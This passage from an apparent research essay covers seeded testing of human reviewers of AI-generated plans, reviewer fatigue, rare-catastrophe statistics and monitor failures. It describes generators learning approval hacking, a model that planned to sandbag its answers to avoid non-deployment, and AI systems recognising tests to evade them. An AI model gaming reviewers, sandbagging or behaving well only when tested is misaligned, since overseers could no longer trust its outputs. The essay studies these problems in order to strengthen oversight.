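Here C is the number of reviews the person can do before tiring. With C = 25, the chance is 100% at first, 50% after 50 reviews and 20% after 65. When this simulated reviewer received all 125 actions in the test, 57% of the dangerous ones got through. When an automatic filter passed on only the 64% of actions it rated riskiest, 42% of the dangerous ones got through. These results depend on the assumed fatigue, since no people took part.

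Fatigue is still a problem for experiments on selection pressure. A manager who chooses from sixteen plans reads four times as much as one who chooses from four, so if she chooses worse, the reason may be tiredness rather than selection pressure. The experimenter can keep the workload equal by giving some managers sixteen plans for one launch and others four plans for each of four launches.

Reviewer fatigue may also affect what a generator learns. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that training on the approvals of tired reviewers could teach a model to write confident, oversimplified plans that are easy to skim. They do not test this experimentally, but if they are right, a laboratory test with rested reviewers could miss this form of approval hacking.

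### Slipping bad plans into the queue

In *seeded testing*, an experimenter adds plans with a known fatal flaw to the reviewers' normal queue and measures the *catch rate*, the share of these plans that they reject. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, recommends such tests for people who oversee AI agents. The experimenter can invent the bad cases or reuse real past ones. For past cases, people with enough time first work out the right verdict, and the experimenter then checks how often reviewers with a normal workload reach it. If careful reviewers find fatal flaws in 30 old plans and busy colleagues reject 12 of those, the catch rate is 40%. This rate doesn't account for flaws that the careful reviewers missed.

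Airports have long used a similar method called threat image projection. Software adds a picture of a bomb, gun or knife to the X-ray image of a real bag and immediately shows the screener whether a suspected item was one of these pictures. *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025) analysed 1.2 million projections from four years at a European airport. It also used the results of 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to smuggle real prohibited items through security in their bags. Screeners caught 79% of the real items and a larger share of the projected ones.

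The seeds therefore made the screeners look better than they were. But screeners who caught more projected items also caught more real ones. An increase of one standard deviation in the detection rate for projected items raised the odds of passing a covert test by nearly half. So seeds are more useful for comparing reviewers or periods than for estimating how many real threats get through.

Judging one person takes many seeds. Buser and colleagues needed about 100 projections per screener for a reliability of 0.7, meaning that 70% of the variation in scores reflected real differences between screeners. The software projected an item onto 2.9% of images, and at that rate a manager would have to review about 3,400 plans to see 100 seeds. Most companies can therefore measure a team but not each manager.

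Seeding also makes reviewers more alert. People are more likely to miss things that rarely occur, and airports insert fake threats into X-ray images partly to counter this. A manager who regularly finds a bad plan in her queue will probably read more carefully than one who sees only good plans, so her catch rate without seeds may be lower than the measured one.

A manager who rejects every plan has a catch rate of 100%, so the experimenter also has to include sound plans and count how many the manager rejects. The airport data lacked a comparable measure of false alarms. Someone also has to collect and study the results. The US government's audit office (GAO, 2016) recommended that the airport screening agency gather complete projection data and analyse them nationally.

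### Seeds from a trained generator

A tester usually makes a seed by inserting a flaw into a sound plan, for example a delivery date before the factory opens. The flaw may clash with the rest of the plan, much as a bomb projected into an airport X-ray image may lie at an odd angle to everything else in the tray. *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2025) studied this problem with 83 screeners and 600 projected threats. It estimated that poor alignment reduced the miss rate by 6.5 percentage points in the affected images. Only about one image in six was affected, so without this fault the airport's overall miss rate would have been 12.8% instead of 11.7%.

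Clumsy seeds had only a small effect there, but the gap could be much larger for plans. A tester's flaws have not been through any selection, whereas a generator trained on approval has learned from the flaws that reviewers missed. Suppose reviewers catch 90% of obvious flaws and 20% of subtle ones, and half the testers' seeds have each kind. The catch rate is then 55%. Suppose the generator's failing plans are also half and half before training. Reviewers approve 10% of those with obvious flaws and 80% of those with subtle ones, so 89% of the failing plans they approve have subtle flaws. If training makes new failing plans resemble the approved ones, the catch rate for the new plans is:

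0.11 × 90% + 0.89 × 20% ≈ 28%

The testers' seeds would still give 55%, so they wouldn't reveal the change. To detect it, the experimenter can take seeds from the generator itself:

1. Save a copy of the generator from before its training on approval, and have both versions write plans for the same tasks.
2. Identify the plans that fail by running them in a sandbox, or by giving specialists plenty of time to examine them.
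3. Pick seeds at random from each version's failing plans. Picking those that had already fooled a reviewer would bring in the optimizer's curse.
4. Put all the seeds in the usual format and mix them with sound plans from both versions.
5. Compare the catch rates.

A lower catch rate for the trained version's seeds would show that reviewers under normal working conditions approve more of its failing plans. If the true catch rates were 55% and 28%, about 50 seeds from each version would give the usual 80% chance of detecting the difference. The second step is the weakest, because a flaw that the specialists also miss never becomes a seed.

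The same queue can test remedies, such as hiding a plan's explanations from reviewers. In Anthropic's design, the automatic check receives the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't use them to persuade it to approve something. A company could show some managers a seed's full text and others only its steps and budget. If the second group catches more seeds without rejecting more sound plans, the explanations are misleading the reviewers.

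### Disasters too rare to count

Suppose a company has carried out 300 approved plans without a catastrophe. If each plan has the same independent chance p of ending in one, the probability of such a clean record is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with the record:

(1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.01

If a company carries out n plans without a catastrophe, the upper limit on the catastrophe rate, at 95% confidence, is about 3/n. This shortcut is called the *rule of three*. So 300 plans without a catastrophe show only that the rate is probably below 1%. At a rate of 0.9%, a company that carries out 1,000 plans a year would expect nine catastrophes annually. To lower the limit to 0.01%, it would need about 30,000 plans without a catastrophe.

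The calculation also assumes that the plans are independent. If the 300 plans fell into 30 groups, and the plans in each group succeeded or failed together, the limit would be about 10%. Results from 300 small advertising campaigns are also weak evidence about the risks of replacing a hospital's records system.

Outcomes alone are therefore a poor way to tell whether training has made catastrophes more common. If training doubled the rate from 0.1% to 0.2%, the company would need to carry out about 23,500 plans from each version of the generator to have the usual 80% chance of detecting the increase.

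Seeds make it possible to estimate the risk from two quantities that are easier to measure:

share of plans with an undetected catastrophic flaw = share of plans with such a flaw × (1 − catch rate)

Suppose specialists find catastrophic flaws in 10 of 2,000 plans, or 0.5%, and reviewers catch 60% of similar flaws planted as a test. Then about 0.2% of plans have a catastrophic flaw that reviewers miss. About 92 planted flaws would be enough to measure the catch rate to within 10 percentage points. The 0.2% estimate will be too low if the specialists overlook some flaws or if planted flaws are easier to catch than natural flaws.

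If an automatic check reads the plans before a person does, the seeds should go through both. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) similarly proposes measuring how reliably the whole process catches problems with AI agents, counting the failures of both automatic monitors and people. Measuring each stage separately can be misleading. In Anthropic's experiment, the commands that the automatic check missed were also harder for people to catch. The check allowed 116 of the dangerous commands, and the testers refused only 6 of these. They would have refused about 16 if their mistakes had been unrelated to those of the check.

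### When the generator recognises a test

A generator might pass a test only because it recognises that it is being tested. Volkswagen did this with ordinary software, programming diesel cars to detect emissions tests and pollute less during them. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues, 2025) explains how much this could weaken the evidence from AI tests.

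In their example, a coding assistant has a 50% chance of being bad, meaning disposed to write insecure code, and its developer runs 1,000 tests. If a bad assistant wrote insecure code 1% of the time regardless of the circumstances, its chance of passing every test would be 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.004%. A perfect record would then reduce the odds that the assistant is bad to less than 1 in 20,000. But a bad assistant that recognises every test will pass as reliably as a good one, so a perfect record leaves the probability that the assistant is bad at 50%. If a bad assistant would recognise 990 of the tests and behave well on those, only the other ten provide evidence, and passing them all lowers the probability only to 47%.

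The evidence that models can recognise tests is suggestive, but none of it concerns plan review. Kovařík and colleagues describe a test in which Claude 3.7 read that a high score in biology would prevent its deployment. It planned to give wrong answers, then reasoned that this might be a test of ethical behaviour and answered correctly. In mid-2025, models' scores on tests of situational awareness were still unimpressive, and the researchers knew of deception by AI only in simulated settings, but those models are now old. The 2026 experiment with o3 by Højmark and colleagues showed that beliefs about grading can strongly affect behaviour, but it didn't test whether models recognise tests.

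A generator that has learned to write bold forecasts will probably write them in a test too, but a test could miss a generator that holds back misleading plans whenever it suspects one. The best protection is to choose plans for checking only after the generator has written them for real requests. Delayed scoring and randomised execution can both work this way. If every plan has the same chance of being checked, the generator can't save its misleading plans for the unchecked cases. But if the company checks only cheap plans, a generator that knows this could still mislead reviewers about the expensive ones.

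### Consent and safeguards

A harmful seed does no damage if nobody acts on it. In Anthropic's experiment, only the text of the request changed, so approving it never ran anything dangerous. Plans are harder to contain, because a manager who approves a launch may phone a supplier the same afternoon. The company therefore has to intercept the approval of a seed before anyone acts on it, and should test the interception with harmless seeds first. Someone outside the review team should keep a list of all the seeds and be able to withdraw them at once.

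Reviewers should agree beforehand to occasional unannounced seeds. Their agreement need not spoil the test. The airport's screeners knew that the software was monitoring their performance, and the paid testers knew that someone was evaluating them, though not on what, yet both groups still missed threats. Reviewers should also learn afterwards which plans were seeds. Airports give this feedback immediately, but an experimenter comparing two generators should wait until the experiment ends.

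Mitchell and colleagues warn that such monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance and that employers could reuse the data to judge performance. They suggest responding to missed seeds with a break, a change of task or more training. Some airports already reward or penalise screeners for their scores. This is a poor model for plan review because few managers would see enough seeds for a fair score, and rewards or penalties would encourage them to look for signs that a plan is a seed instead of checking whether it would work. The company should report results only for whole teams and let reviewers decline to take part without penalty.

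Carrying out a harmful plan may hurt customers, patients or employees who haven't agreed to the risk. A field trial should therefore include only plans that the company could responsibly have approved anyway and whose effects it can reverse. The trial also needs a limit on losses, a rule for stopping early and someone independent who can enforce both. People who face more than everyday risks should be able to refuse. A plan that fails these conditions can still be used as a seed in review, without being carried out.

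The experimenter keeps the trained generator because its failing plans may be unusually convincing, so it needs safeguards too. The company should keep the generator and its seeds out of ordinary use. It should also exclude approvals of seeds from all training data, because training on them would reward a generator for plans that fooled the reviewers.
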